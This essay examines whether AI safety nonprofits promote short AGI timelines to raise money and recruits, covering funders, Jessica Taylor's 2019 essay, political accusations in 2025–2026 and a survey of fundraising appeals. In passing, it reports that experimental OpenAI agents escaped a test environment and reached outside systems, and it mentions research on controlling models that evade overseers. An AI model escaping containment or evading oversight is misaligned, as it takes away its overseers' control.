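# Short AI timelines and urgency claims as fundraising and recruitment tools

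## AI timelines, the safety organizations and their money

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that try to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a new pathogen or by escaping human control. They do research, campaign for laws, train newcomers and give out grants. Many of them say that very capable AI may be only a few years away. Most also need money and people, and critics argue that this gives them a motive to predict near dates, because near dates make their appeals urgent and urgency attracts donations and recruits. Defenders reply that the organizations predict near dates because they believe them, and that it would be wrong to hold such a belief and keep quiet about it.

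People in this dispute often confuse whether a claim about AI timelines benefits those who make it with whether the claim is false. A fire brigade may raise money by warning of a dry summer, and the warning may still be correct.

### What a timeline is

A *timeline*, in this field, is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. People speak of *short timelines* when much of the probability falls within about five years. The level they name most often is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Suppose that a forecaster, at the end of 2026, holds these beliefs about AGI:

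| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 7% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 62% |
| 2036–2040 | 13% | 75% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 87% |
| after 2050, or never | 13% | 100% |

The *median* is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, here the end of 2032. Forecasters prefer it to the mean because assumptions about the bottom row change the mean but not the median. If the last 13% falls around 2070 on average, the mean is about 2038. If it falls around 2100, the mean is about 2042, and if any of it stands for "never", there is no mean.

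Most AI timelines have a long tail of later dates, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive at any point after it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adds that computing power and human labor will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

The forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 12% chance of arriving in 2028 itself, the highest for any single year. Three statements therefore describe the forecast correctly: "AGI could arrive by 2028", "AGI will probably not arrive by 2028", and "AGI is likelier to arrive in 2028 than in any other year". None of them is deceptive in itself. A 20% chance of something enormous is a good reason to act, and people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. But a donor who hears only the first statement may well come away with a date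 earlier than the forecaster's median, and one who hears only the second may relax too much.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave a year-by-year scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from spring 2026, gives a timeline close to the invented one (SWE is software engineering). It gives about a 30% chance that AI will contribute more than people do to research at the leading AI company by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. The author warns that these numbers are not very stable and had changed within the previous week.

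### Different events, different dates

The forecast date for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition covers 90% of all jobs, it includes physical work such as construction and cutting hair, and the limits of robotics may delay the date. The date comes sooner if the definition covers only work done at a computer.

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It might arrive years after AGI, while firms and governments work out what to do with the new systems. It might also arrive before AGI, through several specialized systems.

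Automated AI research is a narrower idea still, in which AI does the work of the people who build AI. One reason to expect it early is that AI systems are unusually good at writing software that is easy to test. In Redwood Research's description, the system writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a single bad decision rarely ruins the project. Much of AI research can't be done this way, though, because the experiments are expensive or someone has to judge which idea is worth trying.

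Forecasters distinguish several milestones, so a prediction of "2027" is unclear unless it names the event. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "Automated Coder" exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026 they all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, but gave only a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

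Subtracting the median date of one event from the median date of a later one doesn't reliably give the median wait between them. If two delays run in a row, and each has an even chance of ending in any year that it is still running, each has a median of one year. The median of their total is about 2.4 years rather than two, because the occasional very long delays add up. In a Redwood Research forecast, the median dates for AI that matches people's contribution to AI research and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart. But the forecast puts the median wait between them at only about 1.75 years if the earlier event comes before 2035. Part of that difference comes from the condition, since progress is probably fast if the earlier event comes that soon.

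### The organizations and what they need

Research groups study how AI systems behave and how to keep them safe. Redwood Research works on ways to stay in control of models that try to get around their overseers, METR tests what new models can do, and Epoch AI collects data on AI progress. Such groups need skilled staff and large grants, but usually need little from the general public. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, and its main supporters are a handful of institutions.

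Campaign groups want laws or public pressure. PauseAI US, for example, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced systems. These groups need volunteers and members, since the size of their following is part of their case to legislators. They also need money that foundations often cannot give. US foundations may not contribute to political campaigns, so that money has to come from individuals and from bodies set up for the purpose. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that large amounts of it were arriving by October 2026.

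Career advisers and training programs ask people for years of their working lives, a larger commitment than most gifts. 80,000 Hours publishes advice on which careers do the most good. BlueDot Impact runs online courses, and MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that BlueDot has trained more than 4,500 people and cites a report from MATS that 80% of MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. The programs depend largely on grants, and the result they can show funders is that applicants decide to change careers.

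Grantmakers choose which of the other organizations to support. They need donors and people who can judge proposals. Coefficient Giving is the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give.

These kinds of organizations overlap, and so do their sources of funding. Coefficient Giving funds both Epoch AI, whose data many people use to think about timelines, and some of the groups that cite such data when they ask for support. The number of organizations that agree on something therefore overstates how many independent opinions there are, though a shared funder does not make the data wrong.

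### Who pays

For about a decade, most of the field's funding has come from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, developed to find grants for Good Ventures to fund. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written in a personal capacity in January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. He added that the groups it supports often get about 80% of their funding from it, and called this "an extreme degree of centralisation".

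When Good Ventures changes its priorities, many organizations are therefore affected. It had recently stopped funding several categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high schools, and the "rationality" community, a network of writers and institutes that took up AI risk early. Todd guessed that many organizations in the neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In a Survival and Flourishing Fund round that Todd helped judge, they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round and gave over $19 million, but funding gaps remained.

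In October 2025, Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked others to correct its blind spots. It said that many of its grantees want no more than half their money from a single source, so each new dollar from elsewhere can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures. It also estimated that philanthropy for climate risk, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies between $450 million and $750 million for AI safety in 2024.

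Much larger sums may now come from people who work at AI companies, especially Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving where it does the most good per dollar. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, and trading opened the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion. Eight months earlier, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. Anthropic also matches gifts of shares from its 5,300 employees.

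Charities have received little of this money so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the pledges are not legally binding. AI safety will also have to share the money with other causes, such as malaria nets and animal welfare. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected roughly $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth, but that figure covers all causes. Stan notes that the projection also assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth.

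The new donors would not necessarily bring new opinions. Transformer expects groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible to do well. It thinks PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and very pessimistic research group, are unlikely to receive much of the money. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of what she calls AI doom, has spent years tracing this money. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, used her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of nearly $3 billion,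 which combines past grants with projected ones.

Her map is useful for showing who funds whom and how concentrated the funding is, a point on which she and Coefficient Giving agree. The total is weaker evidence. At the 2024 rate, it would equal four to seven years of philanthropy for the whole field. Money that nobody has given yet cannot have paid for a forecast published years ago, although the hope of receiving it may affect what organizations say now. Any such total also risks counting the same dollar twice, because grantmakers fund other grantmakers. Even an accurate total could not show what the public would have thought of AI without the spending.

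### A few expert funders or many small donors

The same sentence about 2028 serves a different purpose depending on which donors it is addressed to. Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal was for people able to give $250,000 a year or more, while a campaign group's email may go to thousands of people who might give $50.

A professional grantmaker can read a table like the one above and probably has its own. It will ask about the applicant's staff, plan and budget, and a near date alone should not be enough to win a grant. But the funder and applicant may share a mistake. If the funder's timelines are too short, applicants with the same timelines look sensible and skeptics look uninformed, so money can go to the wrong applicants even if nobody exaggerates. Transformer raises a similar worry about groupthink, since many of the people who monitor Anthropic share a worldview with many of its employees.

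Small donors mostly see a sentence about timelines, not the probability distribution behind it. They have no staff to check the claim, so the choice between "could" and "probably not" matters more to them. But a group with ten thousand small donors does not have to please any one of them. Anthropic's employees fall somewhere between small and large donors. They are numerous and newly rich, and their daily work gives them their own view of how fast AI is moving.

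How a group is funded affects what would count as evidence for the critics' charge. When a research group gets its money from four or five institutions, a frightening public statement makes little sense as a way to raise small donations. It is more likely aimed at recruits, legislators or the institutions themselves. Studies of how ordinary people respond to urgent appeals are therefore directly relevant to a campaign group that depends on its mailing list for money, but only loosely relevant to a laboratory with one large grant.

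## The charge that near dates are rewarded

Critics argue that near dates bring an organization more money and recruits than distant dates do. They say that organizations notice this, or else the ones that happen to give near dates grow while the others stay small. They conclude that donors and recruits hear earlier dates than the evidence warrants.

The first premise is plausible even if every donor is sensible. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can invest their money and give it away in 2045, when it may be clearer what helps, but someone who expects AGI in 2029 can't wait that long. A student deciding whether to finish a doctorate before looking for a job faces the same choice. But a very near date could also put people off by making the problem look hopeless, so the premise needs evidence about how people respond.

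The second premise can be true without anyone scheming. A director who sends out two appeals will see which one raised more. A group whose founders expect AGI in 2060 may never raise enough to hire anyone, and then few people hear its forecast. Some campaigners are open about the uses of a forecast. The leader of PauseAI US has written that a good timeline estimate can be worth making partly as a tool for outreach, and gave *AI 2027* as an example. In the same post, though, the leader complains that people in the field spend too much time on timelines, because most changes in the forecast should not change what they do.

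The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because near dates can also hurt the groups that give them. A group that names a year looks foolish if nothing happens by then, and a grantmaker with its own forecast may mark down an applicant who exaggerates. The critics need to show that the pressure toward near dates is stronger than these pressures against them. They also need to say how much stronger, since a bias of three months would hardly matter to a donor but one of fifteen years would matter a great deal.

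### Exaggeration, bias and selection

Rewards could make the predicted dates too early through deliberate exaggeration, sincere bias or selection. Critics often don't distinguish between these, although each would produce different evidence.

If an organization's leaders are deliberately exaggerating, they might, for example, believe that AGI will arrive around 2040 but tell donors 2030. What they say and do in private should then differ from what they say in public. Their bets and anonymous survey answers should imply later dates than their appeals do, and they should go on saving for retirement and signing long leases. A single leaked memo could prove the charge against a particular group.

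In sincere bias, the leaders believe the 2030 date they give, although a neutral person with the same evidence would say 2040. People readily accept arguments that make their own work important, and they hear many of those arguments from colleagues who already accept them. One participant in a forum discussion about timelines described how hard it is, even in long conversations, to pull people out of an "AGI IS COMING attractor state". Biased believers give the same date in private as in public, so leaks would not reveal a difference, and they would bet on 2030 and spend their money accordingly. The signs of this bias are forecasts that repeatedly miss in the same direction, and dates that move closer after good news about AI but hardly move back after disappointments.

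Selection can mislead the public even if every forecaster is honest and their errors cancel out. Suppose that a hundred forecasters have median dates for AGI that follow a bell curve centered on 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. If journalists and donors pay attention only to the ten with the earliest dates, the average date they hear is about 2031, nine years earlier than the whole group's average. A critic could test for this by asking a random sample of an organization's staff for their dates, which should be later than those of its best-known speakers if selection is at work. The public can also focus on one part of a forecast over another. In a later argument over *AI 2027*, one participant suggested that its creators had thought the scenario was the point, but that the public reception was much more about the timelines.

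People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work in AI safety than people who expect it in 2080, so staff at AI safety organizations would probably give earlier dates than other experts even if donors did not reward near dates. If a survey found such a difference, we could not tell from the survey what caused it.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, set out the best-known version of the charge in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She described her evidence as highly suggestive but short of proof. The essay begins with an AI organization that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of the reasons for thinking so were secret because publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. A reader guessed that the organization was MIRI.

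Taylor argues that to get a large sum, the leader of any project has to claim that it is worth the money, and that an AI project is worth more if AI is feasible soon. Her main example is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. By 2013, Taylor writes, many people already considered it a failure. She also cites the Fifth Generation project. Starting in 1982, the Japanese government spent about $400 million on it, trying to create AI with a new kind of parallel computer, but it also failed.

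These cases show that funders sometimes pay for promises that are much too optimistic, but not that a more cautious proposal would have received less, because Taylor does not compare them with any cautious proposals. They also concern people who promised to build something, whereas AI safety groups ask for money to prevent something, so their donors will not be waiting for a working machine in 2029. One commenter on the essay linked the charge to organizations that sell advice, such as think tanks and universities, arguing that advice is worth more when a new technology seems to bring both great opportunities and great risks. The commenter added that both might still be real.

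The essay also compares fears about AI with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear weapons and used this to justify building more. Taylor had heard people in AI safety say that others would soon build AGI carelessly, so the careful people had to build it first. A commenter objected that Taylor's own source on the missile gap described faulty intelligence and political manipulation, which falls short of a lie. The rest of the essay is also unclear about whether it is alleging lies or something less.

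Taylor's complaint about secrecy is stronger. If the reasons for a forecast are secret, outsiders can't tell an organization with good reasons from one with none. Several commenters defended some secrecy. One pointed out that physicists had good reason not to discuss publicly whether nuclear weapons were possible. Another suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish the full probability distribution and estimate how much of it depends on reasons that must stay private. Today's best-known forecasts are much easier to examine than the one Taylor described. The AI Futures Project, for example, publishes its definitions and probabilities, and announces when it changes them.

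The last part of the charge concerns how AI researchers treat people who doubt them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time could not produce general intelligence, and AI researchers shunned him. Taylor thought the same was happening to Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long argued that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would not be enough for reasoning. In 2018 Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to agree. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, replied that saying something louder was not saying it first. Taylor took this to mean that everybody knew Marcus was right and resented him for saying so.

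Lipton replied in the comments that he agreed with many of Taylor's points but thought she had quoted him slightly out of context, and Taylor added a note to the essay. He also wrote that Marcus was inclined to talk hopefully about AGI in the fairly near term, while he was considerably more skeptical. So the example does not fit the theory well, because Lipton, who had criticized Marcus, thought AGI was further away than Marcus did and was annoyed about who got the credit.

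### Replies to Taylor

The longest exchange was with Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander first objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor kept switching between accusing people of lying and accusing them of honestly reporting conclusions they had reached through unconscious bias. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then retreated to saying she probably had some bias, like everyone else.

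Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud. She wrote that she did not know how far Madoff was conscious of lying, but she knew that he had run a pyramid scheme, and that such schemes often work by keeping things unconscious. This is a fair defense of studying incentives without knowing what people think, but it doesn't quite justify the title. Investigators could establish Madoff's fraud without knowing his thoughts because the money was missing. The equivalent evidence for AI timelines would be an error in the forecasts, and Taylor's essay does not try to demonstrate one. Its argument is about sincere bias and perhaps selection, but most readers will take its title as an accusation of deliberate exaggeration.

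Alexander's second objection was that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias toward long timelines. If people could find such stories whether or not the field was biased toward early dates, finding them should not change anyone's mind. As a better test, he suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Taylor replied that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying. She noted that courts don't dismiss a case because a clever lawyer could argue the other side, since some cases are stronger than others. She added that if someone did find a bias toward late dates, the bias toward early ones would still exist.

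Other commenters gave evidence that distant dates were rewarded. In 2019 most AI researchers expected AGI to take a long time, and many regarded short timelines as hype. Some had lived through the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier hopes failed, and feared another. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers, regularly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. A professor could gain respect by sounding sober about AGI. Another commenter noticed that the safest thing to say was that AGI was remote but that narrower kinds of AI would have profound effects. This makes the speaker's field sound important without requiring anyone to think about the more alarming prospect of AGI.

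Taylor accepted that this was a reason to expect distortion in favor of mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, and said that one could model it along with the other distortions. This concession matters because, if there are pressures in both directions, we can't tell which way the final forecasts are wrong just by listing the pressures toward early dates. We have to measure the pressures on both sides. One commenter agreed with Taylor that the pressure toward short timelines was real, and strong in practice, but still put significant probability on short timelines for technical reasons.

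Another reply dealt with people who sound as if they expect AGI soon but are only planning for it. Suppose an organization thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2030, but that its work this year would do ten times as much good in that case, because fewer other people will have had time to work on the problem. Its expected benefit from preparing for early AGI is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units from preparing for later AGI. It can reasonably spend most of its effort on a case it considers unlikely. Someone in the thread answered that people should first work out how probable each outcome is, and only then consider how much each one matters. Otherwise staff as well as donors can easily start to treat "we are planning for 2030" as "we expect AGI by 2030".

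The dispute rested on a technical disagreement. Taylor admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for near AGI convincing. A draft forecast discussed in the thread used AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a reference point. The draft gave a 99% probability that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games. A critic of the draft would have said about 50%. Readers who agreed with the 99% figure had much more reason to look for a social explanation of short timelines than readers whose estimates were closer to 50%.

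Six years after the essay, one commenter returned to the thread and wrote of having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The commenter now thought that the people who talked AI up in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that most people underrated it. They had still made some bad arguments, in the commenter's view, and "AGI" may have been the wrong word. This does not settle who was right about AGI itself. Taylor's essay also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a period that runs until 2029.

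### The political accusations of 2025 and 2026

Taylor was writing for people who already cared about AI risk. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a related charge to a far larger audience. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry, here through rules that Anthropic could afford to follow and startups could not. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked the attack, called it "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the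 charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks's argument differed from Taylor's in that the reward he had in mind was favorable regulation, and he was talking about danger in general more than about dates. Most AI safety organizations sell no AI, so they would gain nothing from rules that kept startups out of the market. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) described the core of the accusation as the claim that the whole conversation about AI safety is one large company's commercial tactic, and called this a convenient line for "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), safety groups gave the harsher explanation that Sacks and OpenAI, whose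 chief strategy officer had made similar comments that week, were trying to intimidate their critics.

In November 2025 Sacks called the nonprofits and their donors the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Weiss-Blatt's map of the funding and a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries also differ in their press, their governments and much else. Comparing American opinion before and after the spending would have tested his claim more directly.

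Roytburg also collected some answers. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said that it considered technology a great benefit to humanity and supported nonpartisan work on the risks. That addresses the word "doomer" but not the question of incentives. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a more useful point. He said that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If he is right, the donors' money is unlikely to have produced most of the public's distrust. It would also mean that the warnings about extinction had not worked very well on the public, which counts against the view that they are a powerful way to raise money from it.

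The argument intensified in 2026. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had by then left the government, was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading "doom", and that the administration's critics called this a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

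One episode from that month fits the idea of selection unusually well. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned. His public letter said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long and hostile history of the rationality community, thought that most people who had recently begun to worry about AI had done so because of this letter. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt". But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) he argued that Coxon had belonged to an organized network before he joined either company, and that the network had helped to stage the resignation for the media. On Goertzel's account,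 Coxon said what he honestly believed, and other people made sure that over a hundred million readers saw it. Even if Goertzel is right about the network, the promotion doesn't affect whether Coxon's claim is true.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further in October with *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Its account begins on July 21, when OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced AI bills two days later. Both had received donations from Anthropic. On July 28, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the government to slow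 automated AI development.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support, and Wang traces their links to effective altruism. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for instance, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

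These links are good evidence that the organizers moved in the same circles and drew on some of the same money, but weaker evidence of premeditation. Nobody in the network needed to plan the July incident, because the companies involved disclosed it themselves, and people who already wanted a slowdown would naturally respond quickly. Campaigners against drunk driving also know each other and write to legislators after a bad crash. The article has little to do with near dates either, since someone can want to slow AI development without believing that AGI will arrive by 2030.

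Three weeks later, Williams (2026) made almost the opposite accusation against the same movement. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argued that effective altruists had grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Someone could believe both Wang and Williams, for instance by supposing that the movement wants only the kind of slowdown that suits Anthropic. But they attribute opposite purposes to the movement's money and friendships. Alexander had warned in 2019 that people could do much the same with any group's incentives.

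The accusers have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) covered criticism of his holdings while he was in office. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold large parts of their AI investments. But Gizmodo noted that Craft had also put money into Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and that Vultron's press release mentioned Sacks's White House job. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim about AI, it would refute Sacks's claims as well as those of the organizations he attacks.

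### Motive and truth

A motive to say something does reduce how much a listener should learn from hearing it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Take a donor who thinks that there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and then hears a forecaster say "by 2030". What the donor should think next depends on how often the forecaster would say this if it were true and how often if it were false. With invented numbers:

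| Forecaster | Says "by 2030" if true | Says "by 2030" if false | Donor's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for near dates | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Strong reward for near dates | 95% | 70% | 37% |
| Says it whatever the evidence | 100% | 100% | 30% |

In the first row the calculation is 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63. As the reward grows, the statement raises the donor's probability by less and less, until it stays at 30%. The statement never lowers it below 30%, because the forecaster would have to say "by 2030" more often when it was false than when it was true, and a reward for near dates gives no reason to do that. A critic can therefore use the motive to argue that donors should ignore an organization's dates, but not to argue that AGI is far away. By the same arithmetic, donors should take a strongly rewarded forecaster seriously when that forecaster says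 "later", because their probability should then fall from 30% to about 7%.

This discount applies only to what the donor takes on trust. If the forecaster also publishes data and an argument, the donor can check them or ask someone with different interests to do so. The forecaster's need for a grant doesn't make a sound argument unsound. Adelstein made roughly this point about donors, writing that some rich people's belief that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

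The absence of a motive proves equally little. According to reports summarized by Goertzel, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the end of the decade, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

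## Urgency in appeals for money

Ten recent appeals for money mostly leave out near dates for AGI, which ought to appear there if they bring in money. None of the main pitches gives a year for AGI or a probability that it will arrive by then, and only two give a rough timeframe. Many of the appeals do call for quick donations, but usually because of a matching grant, a hiring round or a chance to change the law.

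### What the appeals say

In December 2025, MIRI asked donors for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). It wanted to warn people about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and to help governments stop companies from building it. Its central claim was that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. On timing, MIRI gave no date and wrote only that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity".

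The campaign group ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that $50 million a year would give the group "a concrete chance" of getting one in the next few years. That timeframe applies to the ban and leaves open when superintelligence would arrive without one. On the forum LessWrong, the plan was first titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. A reader voted against it because the only support for the 10% was a footnote admitting that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. The reader wanted to see a forecasting record, such as old annual reports with accurate predictions of costs and results, but changed their vote after the title was changed. The complaint was fair, but "a concrete chance" gives donors even less to check than a guess of 10%.

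The AI Futures Project is the group best known for its forecast dates. Its donation page, *AI Futures Project*, says that AGI and superintelligence might arrive "within just a few years", citing the group's own research. This is milder than the group's November 2026 forecasts, in which a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027. The page therefore does not exaggerate the forecasts, though the forecasts themselves may be too early.

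The group's earlier appeal, *AI Futures Project* on the crowdfunding site Manifund, was mostly about staff. It asked for $1.9–4.7 million to make up to five job offers and keep working through the end of 2026, and it called a gift "a bet on our team". In September 2025 the group announced that $4.5 million in new grants and gifts had filled most of the gap, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the next $500,000. By reporting that the gap was mostly filled, the group showed that it cared about more than looking desperate. The AI Futures Project says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major donor, so small donors who read "just a few years" can't be funding much of its work.

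Training and research groups tend to justify the urgency of their appeals with their own budgets. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers do research, gives a donation match that ended on March 31, 2026 as the first reason in its section "Why Support AISC Now". Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to study how society should handle superintelligence. Forethought was hiring at the time and feared it would have to turn away good candidates. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, sought $400,000 to expand and to keep 12 months of reserves.

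The other four appeals are for campaigns and grantmakers. Humans in Control is raising money to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) asked for support for a set of grassroots groups. Coefficient Giving sought other large donors, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* invited funders to join a platform for sharing the cost of grants.

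| Appeal | When AI will arrive | Giving deadline or other time pressure | Would the case stand if AGI were 20 years off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No date | Match ended December 31, 2025 | Partly: a treaty would still matter, but there would be more time to get one |
| Miotti and colleagues | No date | Ban possible "in the next few years" | Partly, for the same reason |
| *AI Futures Project* | "Within just a few years", from its own research | Match on $500,000 in 2025 | Much weaker |
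| AI Safety Camp | No date | Match ended March 31, 2026 | Yes: trainees would have longer careers before AGI |
| Forethought | No date | Hiring round | Partly: the research could wait, the candidates could not |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | No date | 12-month reserve target | Mostly |
| Humans in Control | No date | 2028 election | Partly: it also wants companies to be liable for harm |
| Gates | No date; the window to slow AI is "likely short" | Money useful within "weeks" | Much weaker |
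| Coefficient Giving | "In the next decade", according to "many experts" | No deadline, but a "narrow window of opportunity" | Mostly: its reasons are gaps in funding |
| Lightcone Commons | No date | None; funders can join or leave at any time | Yes |

The last column is a matter of judgment, and the ten appeals are not a random sample. They also don't show why organizations say what they do, since an honest group and a cynical one could both write "the next few years". The appeals also leave out what directors tell wealthy donors in private.

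Appeals that give no dates may still rely on short timelines. Many people who read LessWrong already expect AGI soon, so an appeal there can draw on that belief without stating it. Vague wording also protects an organization from making a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Still, the sample is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that organizations give donors an alarming year because it brings in money.

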